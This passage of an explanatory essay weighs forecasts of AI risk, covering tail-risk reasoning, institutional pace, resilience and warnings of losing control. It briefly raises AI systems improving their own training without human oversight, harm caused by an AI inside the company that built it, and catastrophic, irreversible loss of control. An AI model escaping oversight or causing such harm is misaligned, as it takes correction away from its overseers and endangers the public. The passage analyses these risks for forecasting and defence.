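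*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) combines the readings and argues that AI's typical effects are predictable but its worst risks could be extreme. It proposes checking whether simple scaling models still predict performance, and whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. The second check is more useful for detecting a dragon king, because scaling models could keep predicting performance until shortly before feedback took over. Their success so far is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback will take over.

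Makrehchi also finds no singularity in history, meaning a break after which familiar laws and institutions stop working. He lists seven major upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed them. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, seven upheavals without a singularity are still consistent with up to a 35% chance that the next one brings a singularity, even if AI resembles the earlier seven.

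### How institutions affect the harm

Surprising advances in AI capabilities need not have equally surprising effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. For example, even if AI discovers drugs much faster, companies must still run clinical trials that take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent, superintelligent agents.

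The forecasting record gives this argument some support. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but correctly expected small effects on GDP and jobs, and AI did well on virology tests but did not improve novices' laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

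The argument is weaker for deliberate harm. A hospital must test an AI system and train its staff before relying on it, but a criminal who uses AI to write malicious software needs nobody's approval. An AI system could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before the public adopts it. The average pace of adoption may therefore be a poor guide to the worst cases.

Kapoor and colleagues still take these cases seriously. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a model is dangerous or someone misuses it. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The same capability surprise will cause less damage if society becomes more resilient. A forecaster who looks only at AI will then overestimate the risk, or could underestimate it if institutions fail to adapt.

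Even gradual AI progress could be too fast for institutions to keep up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The gradual takeoff he expects could double the world economy in four years, and governments and companies would have to build their defences in that time.
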